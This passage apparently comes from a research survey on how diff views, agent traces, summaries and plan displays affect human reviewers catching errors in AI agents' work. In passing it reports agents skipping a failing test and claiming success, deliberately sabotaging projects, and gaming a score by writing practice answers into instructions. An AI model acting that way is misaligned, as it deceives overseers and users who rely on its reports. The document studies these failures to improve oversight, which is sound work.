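Earlier experiments on checklists had mixed results. Braz and colleagues describe one in which undergraduates with a checklist found more issues than those without one and raised half as many false alarms. Another experiment with students found no significant difference in efficiency, and two studies of requirements documents found no significant difference in the number of defects caught.

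Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues that tested whether a reminder about one kind of fault distracts reviewers from others. An existing comment that pointed out a bug didn't make reviewers overlook other kinds of bugs, and it reminded them of bugs they don't usually look for. This result is more encouraging than that of Becker and colleagues' experiments with planted targets, where practice with one kind of target didn't help people find the other.

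For the to-do application, these results suggest giving reviewers a specific request, such as "check whose data this code can change". It would take a few seconds to read, and it directs the reviewer to a limit missing from the code. Someone has to think of the request first, but a team could reuse it for every change that touches a database.

### Labelled refactorings and coloured code

The previous section described diff tools that recognise moved or reorganised code. One of them, *RAID* (Brito and Valente, 2021), has been tried in daily work. It adds a button marked "R" to GitHub's diffs wherever it detects a refactoring. Clicking the button opens a window that shows the old and new code side by side and highlights any lines that changed between the two versions. For the faulty `clearFinished` function, it would highlight a single line.

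Eight professional developers at one company used RAID for three months. They created 325 pull requests, of which 84 contained refactorings.

| Refactoring | Median lines to review in GitHub's diff | With RAID |
|---|---|---|
| Function moved (32 cases) | 14.5 | 2 |
| Code extracted into a new function (44 cases) | 113 | 55 |

All eight developers considered RAID an improvement, but Brito and Valente didn't count defects or include a comparison group. They also didn't measure total review time, so the line counts show only how much reading RAID could save. The developers clicked only 29% of the buttons that marked moved functions, and when they did, the window typically stayed open for under four seconds. That may be long enough to check two changed lines, or only to confirm that the function had moved.

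Brito and Valente checked the detected moves and extractions by hand and found that 13% of the labels were false. In a separate test on code in Go, which the company used, the detector missed about 20% of refactorings. When the detector misses a refactoring, the reviewer just sees the ordinary diff, but a false label could wrongly reassure the reviewer, as ChangePrism's blue could.

None of these experiments varied syntax colouring, in which an editor gives keywords, names and text different colours. Colouring may do little to help reviewers catch faults, because an editor colours a symbol by its type. The `>` in `membershipLevel > 2`, for example, has the same colour whether or not it is correct. Colouring could still make code quicker to read.

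### Complexity and authorship labels

A display can also show reviewers who wrote the code. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues tested whether this information affects their decisions. The 385 participants reviewed a change that included a proposed revision, which they could accept or reject. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

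Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling revisions as AI-written had no statistically supported effect, and the effect of complexity wasn't detectably different for revisions with that label.

However, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 64.9% said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. These answers could be sincere and still have little influence on decisions about particular pieces of code. The paper also summarises two smaller experiments that did find effects. Huang and colleagues tracked the eyes of 37 students and found that they accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labelled as machine-written. Tang and colleagues found that 28 students put more effort into some kinds of checking, and performed better, when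 they knew that a language model had written the code.

The three experiments used different tasks, so they don't directly contradict one another. But Singh and colleagues had by far the most participants, and their result suggests that a team can't rely on an "AI-written" label to make reviewers careful. Their result on complexity is more useful, because it suggests that reviewers are most likely to approve a bad revision when they find the code hard to follow, which is also when a better display could help most. However, they changed the code itself, so their experiment doesn't show that a clearer display of the same complex code would help.

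### Replication, and the step from short changes to agents' work

None of the display changes tested in these experiments has produced a replicated gain in accuracy. File order comes closest. It had a significant effect on whether reviewers found one of two defects in a single experiment, and there is a consistent pattern in where reviewers comment. Splitting changes and using checklists each helped in at least one early study but not in later ones. The most reliable way to help reviewers find a fault was to tell them what kind of fault to look for. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which many developers who had missed a vulnerability found it once they learned there was one.

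The evidence on speed is no better. D-Diff, the tool for moving lines between commits, saved time, but its users were sorting changes instead of looking for bugs. RAID reduced the number of lines to read, and splitting a change made no clear difference to review time.

Applying these results to agents requires some guesswork. In the experiments on order, splitting and checklists, the changes with planted defects had between about 100 and 260 lines, which people had written or adapted for the experiments. An agent can easily produce ten times as much. The effect of file order probably carries over and may grow, because a longer list gives reviewers more time to tire. In *Does Order Matter?*, each additional file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file would receive a comment. If that pattern holds throughout, a file's odds of receiving a comment in a 20-file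 change are about a quarter of its odds in a 5-file change. The disappointing result for splitting carries over less well, since dividing 1,000 lines into ten reviews is a much bigger intervention than dividing 100 lines into two.

The detection rates are probably higher than they would be in real work. Every participant in those three experiments received code with at least two defects. In a team where most changes are sound, reviewers may expect to find nothing and stop sooner, as people do in visual search. But reviewers at work can usually run the program, ask the author questions and draw on their knowledge of the project.

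The faults in AI-written code may differ from those in human-written code too. People often forget a `break`, while an agent may skip a test and report success. Agents could also do harm on purpose. *Coding With "Enemy"* (Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that most developers who worked with a coding agent failed to notice when it deliberately sabotaged their project. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code, though this doesn't show whether they caught more faults.

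*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* proposes a more direct test, in which developers review agent-written changes using either the diff alone or the diff with one of three additions: the prompt, a short summary of the reasons for the change, or the full record of the agent's session. The researchers intend to measure defects found, false alarms, correct decisions and time. In the to-do application, only the full record is certain to contain the failed test.

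## User studies of agent traces and written reasoning

In the to-do application, the full record of the agent's session contains the failed test, but a reviewer has to find it among several hundred lines. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip or give up on an agent's displayed reasoning because it is too long or takes too much time.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs and found that in 72% of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. A display that drew a person's attention to these contradictions could prevent many failures, but experiments with users so far suggest that this is hard to achieve.

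### Checking an ordinary trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft Research, report three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser. Its trace shows the plan, a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots.

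In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again.

| Task | Completed attempts | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These are failures of the person and the agent together, so not all of them mean that someone overlooked an error. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes a similar result from a comparison of ways to oversee such agents. The method had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on their ability to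 correct them.

Other errors went unnoticed. The agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

The one failed pizza order had a different cause, an error in the log. After the participant added garlic puffs and fries, the log recorded three items in the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. A tidier display of the same log would have repeated the error, so the participant could have caught it only by checking the cart.

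Some participants saw a problem and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and considered that good enough. In signal detection terms, these participants had enough sensitivity to notice the problems but a high criterion for objecting, which a clearer trace wouldn't necessarily lower.

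### Flowchart, cited text and a list of requirements

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart had a box for each important action, arrows showing the order, and a frame around actions the agent repeated. The cited text was a short justification of the answer, with underlined phrases. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. For a question about museum passes, for example, the agent assumed that the family would bring no guests.

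In all three designs, participants could click to see screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and could open the full trace. They judged three finished answers with each design, two wrong and one right. The answers, including their errors, came from real runs of the agent.

| | Flowchart | Cited text | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised, of 23 | 9 (39%) | 12 (52%) | 15 (65%) |
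| Right answers misjudged, of 12 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The counts and d′ are calculated from the percentages in the paper, with half a case added to each count. Participants recognised more wrong answers with the cited text than with the flowchart, but they also misjudged more right ones, so their sensitivity (d′) was about the same. With the list of requirements, they seemed to recognise more wrong answers and misjudge fewer right ones.

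That comparison is suggestive at best. Each design had its own tasks, so the errors shown with the list may have been easier to recognise. Even with identical tasks, a difference between 9 and 15 out of 23 could be due to chance (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.14). The scoring also differed between designs. Participants could answer "insufficient information", which counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with cited text, but for only one of the two wrong answers shown with each of the other designs.

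The list may also have helped participants detect more errors partly because it was inconvenient, which led them to read the original trace. They found the list disconnected from what the agent had done, and they turned to the trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited text. They also took over two minutes longer per answer with the list.

Participants' preferences don't show which design is best. When they ranked the four displays by which they most wanted to use, the list came first on average, narrowly ahead of the cited text, followed by the flowchart and then the ordinary trace. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would help them check an answer, the ordinary trace came first.

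### Why a reasonable process is reassuring

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common explanation was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this is why the flowchart did worst, since it gives the most prominence to the overall process and the least to how each step was carried out.

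A flowchart can still expose a missing step. One task was to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant correctly rejected the agent's answer because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. But if the agent had done this check badly, its box in the flowchart would have looked the same as if the agent had done it well.

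The to-do application has this problem too. A flowchart of the agent's work might show "run tests, edit files, run tests, report success". A careful developer would follow the same steps, but the flowchart would look the same whether the edit fixed the code or disabled the failing test.

People also find it hard to judge from a trace whether an agent has checked its own work. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people independently labelled 40 traces, and their agreement on this question was only fair (Cohen's kappa was 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A reviewer's impression that an agent was thorough is therefore weak evidence that it was.

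Written reasoning can reassure people in a similar way. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people equal numbers of right and wrong answers to difficult science questions. People accepted 57.3% of the answers without the model's reasoning and 64.5% with it, but caught about 45% of the wrong answers either way. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that seeing an AI's reasoning made people agree with it more often, even when they knew the AI lacked a crucial piece of information.

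### The combined interface

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the requirements and assumptions directly below the trace and linked them to it. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted both. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

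Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers swapped the two sets of tasks between the interfaces, so this comparison is fairer than the second study's. They asked participants to spend about five minutes on each answer and to rate their confidence from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
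| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The second and third rows are derived from the averages in the paper. By these figures, participants caught no more errors with the new interface, and accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two fewer correct answers.

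Participants who recognised an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface. This is the main benefit the researchers report, but there may have been no gain in speed, since the estimated effect was −0.65 standard deviations with a 95% confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12. Across all answers, the average time fell by only 12 seconds.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, participants felt much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. A team could have used that difference, for example by asking for a second opinion whenever a reviewer's confidence was below 4. With the new interface, participants were about equally sure in both cases, so their confidence no longer helped identify wrong answers. This finding is also tentative, since it depends on 11 missed errors with each interface, and the interval for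 the rise in confidence (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations) barely excludes zero.

The researchers suspect the green ticks, which they gave to every requirement the agent's trace listed as met, whether or not it was. One participant said a tick seems "100% confident". Such a tick makes the agent's own claim look like an independent check.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and to miss errors elsewhere. For one question about passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art, the agent gave a saving of $195 when the right answer was $265. Checking the arithmetic in such an answer does not show whether the ticket prices are right.

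In two of the four wrong answers, the agent had left something out. In one, it named only one of the three Apple board members who met a condition, and in the other, it reported that no film fitted a description when one did. Screenshots can confirm that the board member it named met the condition, but not that nobody else did. One participant said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

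The list of assumptions seems the most promising part of the design because it shows reviewers choices they might not have known the agent made. Participants in both studies liked it, and some used it to find errors. But the researchers wrote the assumptions themselves, and a real product would need software to identify them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, a benchmark of how well automated monitors find important choices that an agent didn't tell the user about.

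Many participants used the browser to carry out the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life. People at work may therefore do worse than these participants. The participants' effort may also have hidden differences between the interfaces.

### An experiment in which a graph did best

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, got a more encouraging result from 125 students at two American universities. The students checked solutions to school-level arithmetic problems, each with between four and seven steps. They judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step. Every student used one of four formats:

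- Plain text gave the solution as ordinary paragraphs.
- Interactive text gave the same steps one at a time, with buttons for moving forwards and backwards.
- Interactive code turned each step into a line of simplified program code, with a panel that showed the current value of every variable.
- The interactive graph drew each quantity as a node, and linked the nodes with the operations that led from one to the next.

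One of the problems asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. With an invented error added, the graph would look roughly like this:

```
10 tiles  × 6 in  →   60 in  ÷ 12  →   6 ft  ┐

├ × →  60 sq ft
20 tiles  × 6 in  →  120 in  ÷ 12  →  10 ft  ┘
```

The reviewer can see that 60 divided by 12 is 5, not 6, without looking anywhere else. As in Larkin and Simon's pulley problem, the information needed for each step is next to it.

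| Format | Correct judgements | Right step named | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The percentages of correct judgements are hard to interpret because most of the solutions were faulty. Zhou and colleagues used a pool of 450 faulty and 50 sound solutions, and showed each student nine faulty ones and one sound one. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, which is better than the average for any format. A format could therefore raise the score just by making students more suspicious. With only one sound solution per student, the experiment can't measure false alarms well enough to rule this out.

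The figures for naming the right step are much stronger evidence. A student who rejected everything and guessed the step would be right between a seventh and a quarter of the time. Going from 66% to 85%, a highly significant difference (p < 0.001), requires finding more of the errors.

The evidence on speed is weak. In pairwise comparisons, no interactive format was significantly faster than plain text. The paper also reports the same test statistic, to two decimal places, for accuracy, naming the right step, and time. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, so the overall test for a difference in time isn't usable.

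It also isn't clear that the graph itself caused the improvement. Unlike the plain text, all three interactive formats placed the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and gave each variable the same colour wherever it appeared. Interactive text achieved more than half of the graph's gain in correct judgements, and the interactive formats didn't differ significantly from one another. A team might get much of the benefit by adding these features to an ordinary text log.

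### Reconciling the graph with the flowchart

The graph did best in one experiment and the flowchart did worst in another, but these results conflict less than they seem to because the experiments made different comparisons. Zhou and colleagues compared their graph with plain text. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared their flowchart with two other summaries and never tested it against the ordinary trace alone, so the flowchart could be better than the trace even though it came last among the three summaries.

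The most important difference between the two diagrams is probably what they contain. The graph keeps every number and operation, so a reviewer can check each step by repeating it. The flowchart condenses a long session into its main actions. A box for reading the reviews of six hikes shows what the agent set out to do, but the reviewer has to open several screenshots to find out what the reviews said, and some participants didn't open them all. For the to-do application, a graph in the style of Zhou and colleagues would show 40 tests in the first run and 39 in the second, whereas the flowchart would show "run tests" twice.

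Keeping every detail in a display is easier for arithmetic than for work on the web. A seven-step arithmetic solution fits on one screen, and a reviewer can check it using only the problem. A browsing agent may take a hundred steps, and the fact that proves it wrong may be on a page it never opened, which even a complete diagram of its steps would leave out.

The errors differed as well. Each faulty solution in the student experiment came from an existing dataset with nine kinds of labelled error, such as a wrong operator, a wrong unit or a missing step, so the students had a definite step to find. Errors in real runs can be harder to locate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the step people pick as decisive often comes after the one where the wrong belief first entered the agent's plan.

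Errors were also far more common in these studies than they are likely to be in everyday work. Nine tenths of the students' items were wrong, as were two thirds of the items in the second Microsoft study and half in the third. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so a team can't use these detection rates to predict how many errors its reviewers will catch when one run in a hundred is wrong.

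To test this directly, researchers could diagram each of a set of real agent runs twice, once with every value and once as a summary, and have comparable groups judge the same mix of right and wrong results. Until someone does this, the best interpretation is that a diagram helps when it contains what the reviewer needs to check a step, and that a diagram of the agent's intentions may do little more than reassure the reviewer.

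### Ratings, quizzes and error detection

Several other teams have built displays of agent traces and tested them with users, but most of the tests measured something other than error detection. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people working with a coding agent, distinguishes three kinds of oversight that a test can measure. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work, behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check it, and effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with a planted defect.

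The evaluation of XAgen measured only how people felt about the tool. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows the logs of several cooperating agents as a flowchart and uses an AI judge to score each agent's output. Eight people used it to improve agent systems that the researchers had deliberately set up badly. They rated it above raw logs and a commercial dashboard, and liked the flowchart most. The researchers left objective measures, such as the time needed to identify errors, to future work. Participants in the Microsoft study liked their flowchart less than the other two summaries, so even preferences for flowcharts differed between the two studies.

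*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool designed to help people find errors in long written reasoning. Its design is more elaborate, but its evidence has the same gap. The software splits the reasoning into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks factual claims by searching the web, and checks logical steps with a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The display marks suspected errors in red and draws arcs from each one to the later steps it affects.

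Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two examples and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. The researchers didn't measure whether participants found the right steps, and they had no comparison group. They tested the software that produces the red marks on 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 pieces of reasoning. On average, it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. The researchers accept the false alarms because they consider a missed error worse, and a user can click on a mark to see the evidence for it. Nearly half of the false marks arose when the software misjudged an early step and then flagged the steps that followed from it. A user who found that first misjudgment could dismiss many marks together. But the high rating isn't evidence that participants did this, and some found the arcs and links too dense to follow, much as programmers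 had with the wires in LabVIEW.

The tests of VibeTrace and AgentGUI measured performance, but mostly on questions about what an agent had done. In *From Watching to Steering*, 20 people answered faster and more accurately with its display, VibeTrace, than with ordinary logs. But the results combine questions about what happened, where an error was and what caused it, so they don't show how much of the gain was in finding errors.

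VibeTrace also colours failed actions red, which makes some errors quick to find, but a failed action is different from a bad result. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's run contained three red actions. The first hit a temporary limit on web searches and did no harm, while the other two stopped the agent from producing its report. In the to-do application, the failed test run would probably be red both for the agent that repaired the code and for the agent that skipped the test. The edit that followed would have the normal colour in both cases.

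In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a quiz about long agent runs. The questions covered the agent's overall activity, how it spent its time, which files it produced, what it did in the terminal and what went wrong. People took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with AgentGUI, which separates this information into tabs, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the agent's standard dashboard. Both differences were statistically significant, though one participant's score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the gap in accuracy. Both interfaces offered the same kinds of information, so the better results with AgentGUI were probably due to its layout.

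This is good evidence that AgentGUI helps people look things up. Reviewers need to do that, but the quiz questions specified what to look for and included guidance on where to find it. One run in the quiz would have allowed a harder test. The agent was supposed to improve a set of instructions for answering medical questions, and it broke the rules by writing the answers to the practice questions into the instructions. The resulting instructions scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. Zhao and colleagues could have shown people that run without hints and asked whether they would accept the work.

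## Experiments on checking plans and formal specifications

Reviewers can prevent some mistakes by reading an agent's plan before it acts, whereas reading a trace reveals mistakes only after the agent has made them. Many tools now also let reviewers edit the plan.

A plan can show that the agent has misunderstood the goal, left out a constraint, or included an irreversible step, but not how well the agent will carry out each step or what it will do when something unexpected happens. The plan for the delete button, for example, was sensible, but the agent wrote it before the test failed.

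### One plan in three forms

Suppose the same team asks an agent to move finished tasks that are more than a year old from the live database to an archive. The agent proposes this plan:

> I'll select the finished tasks that are more than a year old and copy them to the archive. I'll compare the number of tasks in the archive with the number I selected, delete the originals from the live database, and rebuild the search index. Then I'll report how many tasks I moved.

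The plan doesn't say that the agent should delete the originals only if the two numbers match. If the archive's disk fills up halfway through the copying, an agent that follows the plan literally will find a mismatch and delete the originals anyway. This gap is hard to see in prose because a careful developer who wrote the same sentence would mean the comparison as a condition.

Here is the plan as an editable list:

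1. Select finished tasks more than a year old
2. Copy them to the archive
3. Compare the number in the archive with the number selected
4. Delete the originals from the live database
5. Rebuild the search index
6. Report how many tasks moved

The dangerous step now has its own line, and a reviewer who spots the problem can add "only if the numbers match" to step 4. But the numbering shows only the order of the steps, not whether a mismatch would stop the agent before step 4.

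In a graph of dependencies, an arrow means that one step has to wait for another:

```
1 Select ─┬─→ 2 Copy ────→ 3 Compare ───→ 6 Report
          │
          └─→ 4 Delete ──→ 5 Rebuild index
```

The deletion depends only on the selection from step 1, so no path in the graph leads to it from the copying or the comparison. The graph shows this gap most clearly of all the forms, provided that its arrows show what each step depends on. If the software just links each step to the next, the graph shows only the order of the steps, which the list already gives. If a language model draws the arrows, it may add one from step 3 to step 4 because a sensible plan would include that dependency, even though the agent's instructions don't.

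As the theory of cognitive fit would suggest, the list is better for questions about wording, such as whether "a year old" counts from when the user created the task or finished it. If the team also wanted to keep tasks that several users share, none of the three forms would show that this requirement was missing. The reviewer would have to remember it or see it in a separate list of requirements and assumptions.

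### Letting users edit plans and supervise execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving users improves an agent's results. The 248 participants, recruited online, used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards. The agent carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. Three of its plans were correct and three had faults.

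About half of the participants could edit the plans, as a list of steps, and the others had to accept them. Within each half, about half approved or corrected every action as the agent went along, and the others let it work alone. These are the average shares of tasks with a correct result:

| | Agent works alone | User supervises each action |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts the plan | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

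The researchers found no significant difference between the four groups in these averages.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. The 127 who couldn't edit the plans expressed distrust in about 13% of answers about faulty plans and about 13% of answers about correct ones (calculated from the averages in the paper). The hit rate and false alarm rate were therefore equal, giving a sensitivity (d′) of zero. Being able to edit the plans didn't make people's trust more accurate overall.

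This result is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers scored their trust against expert ratings of the plans rather than the agent's results. Trusting the plan for paying a credit card bill was reasonable even though it had a fault, because the agent got the right result 78% of the time when it worked alone with the original plan.

The currency plan is better evidence. It put two exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so every run with the original plan failed. Yet 80% to 89% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it. A tutorial had explained the one-action limit, but the plan reads as sensible to anyone who forgets it. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

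Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They improved the currency plan slightly, and 10% to 13% of them got a correct result where nobody had before. But they also lowered the average quality of the three correct plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from about 92% to 78%. We would expect this pattern if people can't tell good plans from bad ones, since they would edit both.

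Checking the plan was not enough for the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Working alone, it got the trip right in 3% to 6% of cases. When users supervised each action, this rose significantly, to 22% or 23%. Across all tasks, 235 of 717 attempts with a top-rated plan failed, nearly always because the agent filled in a detail wrongly or didn't produce a valid action.

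Current agents make far fewer errors of this kind, so the success rates are out of date. The findings about people may still hold, because newer models also write plausible plans, and the faults in those plans are probably rarer and subtler, which should make them harder to catch. But participants earned only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, and people spending their own money may read more carefully.

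### Showing how a plan has changed

Participants in that experiment couldn't change the plan once the agent had started. *PLOVER*, by Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), presents a tool that lets users do so. Plover controls a computer through its screen and keeps the plan visible while it works. The user can edit the remaining steps, type a correction, or draw on a screenshot to show where the agent should click. Plover then proposes a revised plan and displays it beside the current one, with a short summary of the differences. It never rewrites completed steps, so the user has to check only the remaining ones.

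Plover also lists "derived constraints", which are the requirements it has inferred so far from the user. For the archive plan, this list might include "finished tasks only" and "more than a year old". A reviewer could notice that the list has no condition about matching numbers, but would again have to think of that condition first.

Venkatesan and colleagues tested Plover on 38 computer tasks that an AI model had failed in earlier tests. Without human help, Plover didn't fully complete 26 of them. The researchers repeated those 26 with a person stepping in about twice per task. This time, 17 succeeded completely, 6 improved to a partial success and 3 still failed.

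The person was the paper's first author, an expert who knew that the first attempts had gone wrong. The researchers therefore call the result an upper bound on what people can repair. It doesn't show whether ordinary users would notice the errors, or whether seeing the two plans side by side helps. Some of the gain may also be luck. Twelve of the 38 tasks succeeded without help after a model had failed them, so some of the other 26 might also have succeeded on a second unaided attempt.

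In two of the three remaining failures, a mistake in the original plan had spread through later steps, and corrections along the way came too late. This is a good reason to check plans before they run, even though the participants in He and colleagues' study checked them poorly.

In a separate test, Plover wrote plans for 25 tasks. It could carry out 97% of the steps, but the plans covered only 62% of the phases in reference versions. A plan can therefore have gaps even when its steps are sensible, so reviewers may need to check for missing phases. The plans probably covered more than 62% of the phases the tasks needed, because the reference versions came from partly random exploration of the programs and may have included unnecessary phases.

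*AgentClick*, by Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026), presents a simpler tool that shows plans from agents such as Claude Code as cards in a web browser. Each card is one step, labelled by type, such as running code or changing a file. The user can edit, reorder or delete cards before the agent starts.

In the paper's example, an agent planned to train an image classifier. In the ordinary text interface, it asked which software framework to use without showing the steps that would follow. In AgentClick, the user saw the whole plan and added two constraints, about saving the model regularly and keeping the graphics processor busy. The agent then followed the amended plan.

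That example is one of three walkthroughs, which Zhuang and colleagues say are not a controlled study. It shows that a user can easily add a constraint they already have in mind. The difficulty with the archive plan is realising that a constraint is missing, and nobody has measured whether AgentClick or Plover helps with that.

### Checking a robot's rules in formal logic

The archive plan is risky partly because its wording is loose. Formal logic removes the looseness, and many researchers have claimed that people can easily understand rules written in it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on people other than the authors. They then tested it on 62 participants, 13 of whom considered themselves familiar with formal methods.

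The title stands for "surprisingly tricky logic" and also for signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when. In this notation, G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". An invented example is

F[0, 20] (robot is at the flag)

which requires the robot to be at the flag at some moment between times 0 and 20.

Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag, in which a blue robot has to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red robots. They also saw a set of rules for the blue robot's route, and had to decide whether every route that obeyed the rules would win. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no route could obey them, or that they allowed blue to lose. Each participant judged 30 cases. The rules appeared in one of three formats:

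- a raw formula
- English text, with each condition on its own line
- a decision tree

Average accuracy was 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, and answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, since half of the rule sets were valid.

The paper reports that format did not significantly predict correct answers, but it gives no separate accuracy for each format, so a modest difference is possible. Participants preferred the English text, and many found the symbols a hindrance. But translating the symbols didn't detectably improve their answers, so unfamiliar notation was not the only difficulty.

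People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match between the two rankings). The 13 participants in the familiar group were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

Most participants leaned towards approval, so they were usually right when the rules were valid and usually wrong when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. For example, a robot that reaches the flag and then runs into an opponent still obeys the invented formula above, but someone who has already pictured a robot obeying it and winning could miss this. Someone who approves the archive plan may make the same mistake by picturing only the case in which the copying works.

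Judging a single case seems to be easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments in which people decided whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula, and those people did better. They had more training and only two answers to choose from, which may explain part of the difference. The result still supports one remedy that Siu and colleagues propose, showing examples of what a rule permits alongside the rule. For the archive plan, an example in which the disk fills up would make the missing condition obvious.

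### Twenty lines to read instead of 17 million

Siu and colleagues' participants had to understand the rules and work out everything that followed from them. Another approach is to have a computer work out all the consequences and leave people only a short statement to understand.

One example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026. It was found with the company's AI model Claude and consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that neither Lean's own checker nor an independently written one found errors.

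As the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains, Lean can establish that a proof proves its statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Someone still has to read the statement. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, that comes to about 20 lines, including a more general version of the hypothesis. The original hypothesis takes up only one or two of them. It concerns a function called zeta (ζ), and it has four parts:

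| Part of the statement | Purpose | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| If ζ(s) = 0 | Limits the claim to zeros of the function | The statement becomes false |
| and s is not a negative even number | Sets aside zeros that mathematicians already knew about | The statement becomes false, because ζ(−2) = 0 |
| and s is not 1 | Sets aside the point where ζ has no value | The meaning stays the same, by luck |
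| then the real part of s is 1/2 | Makes the claim | Nothing is left to prove |

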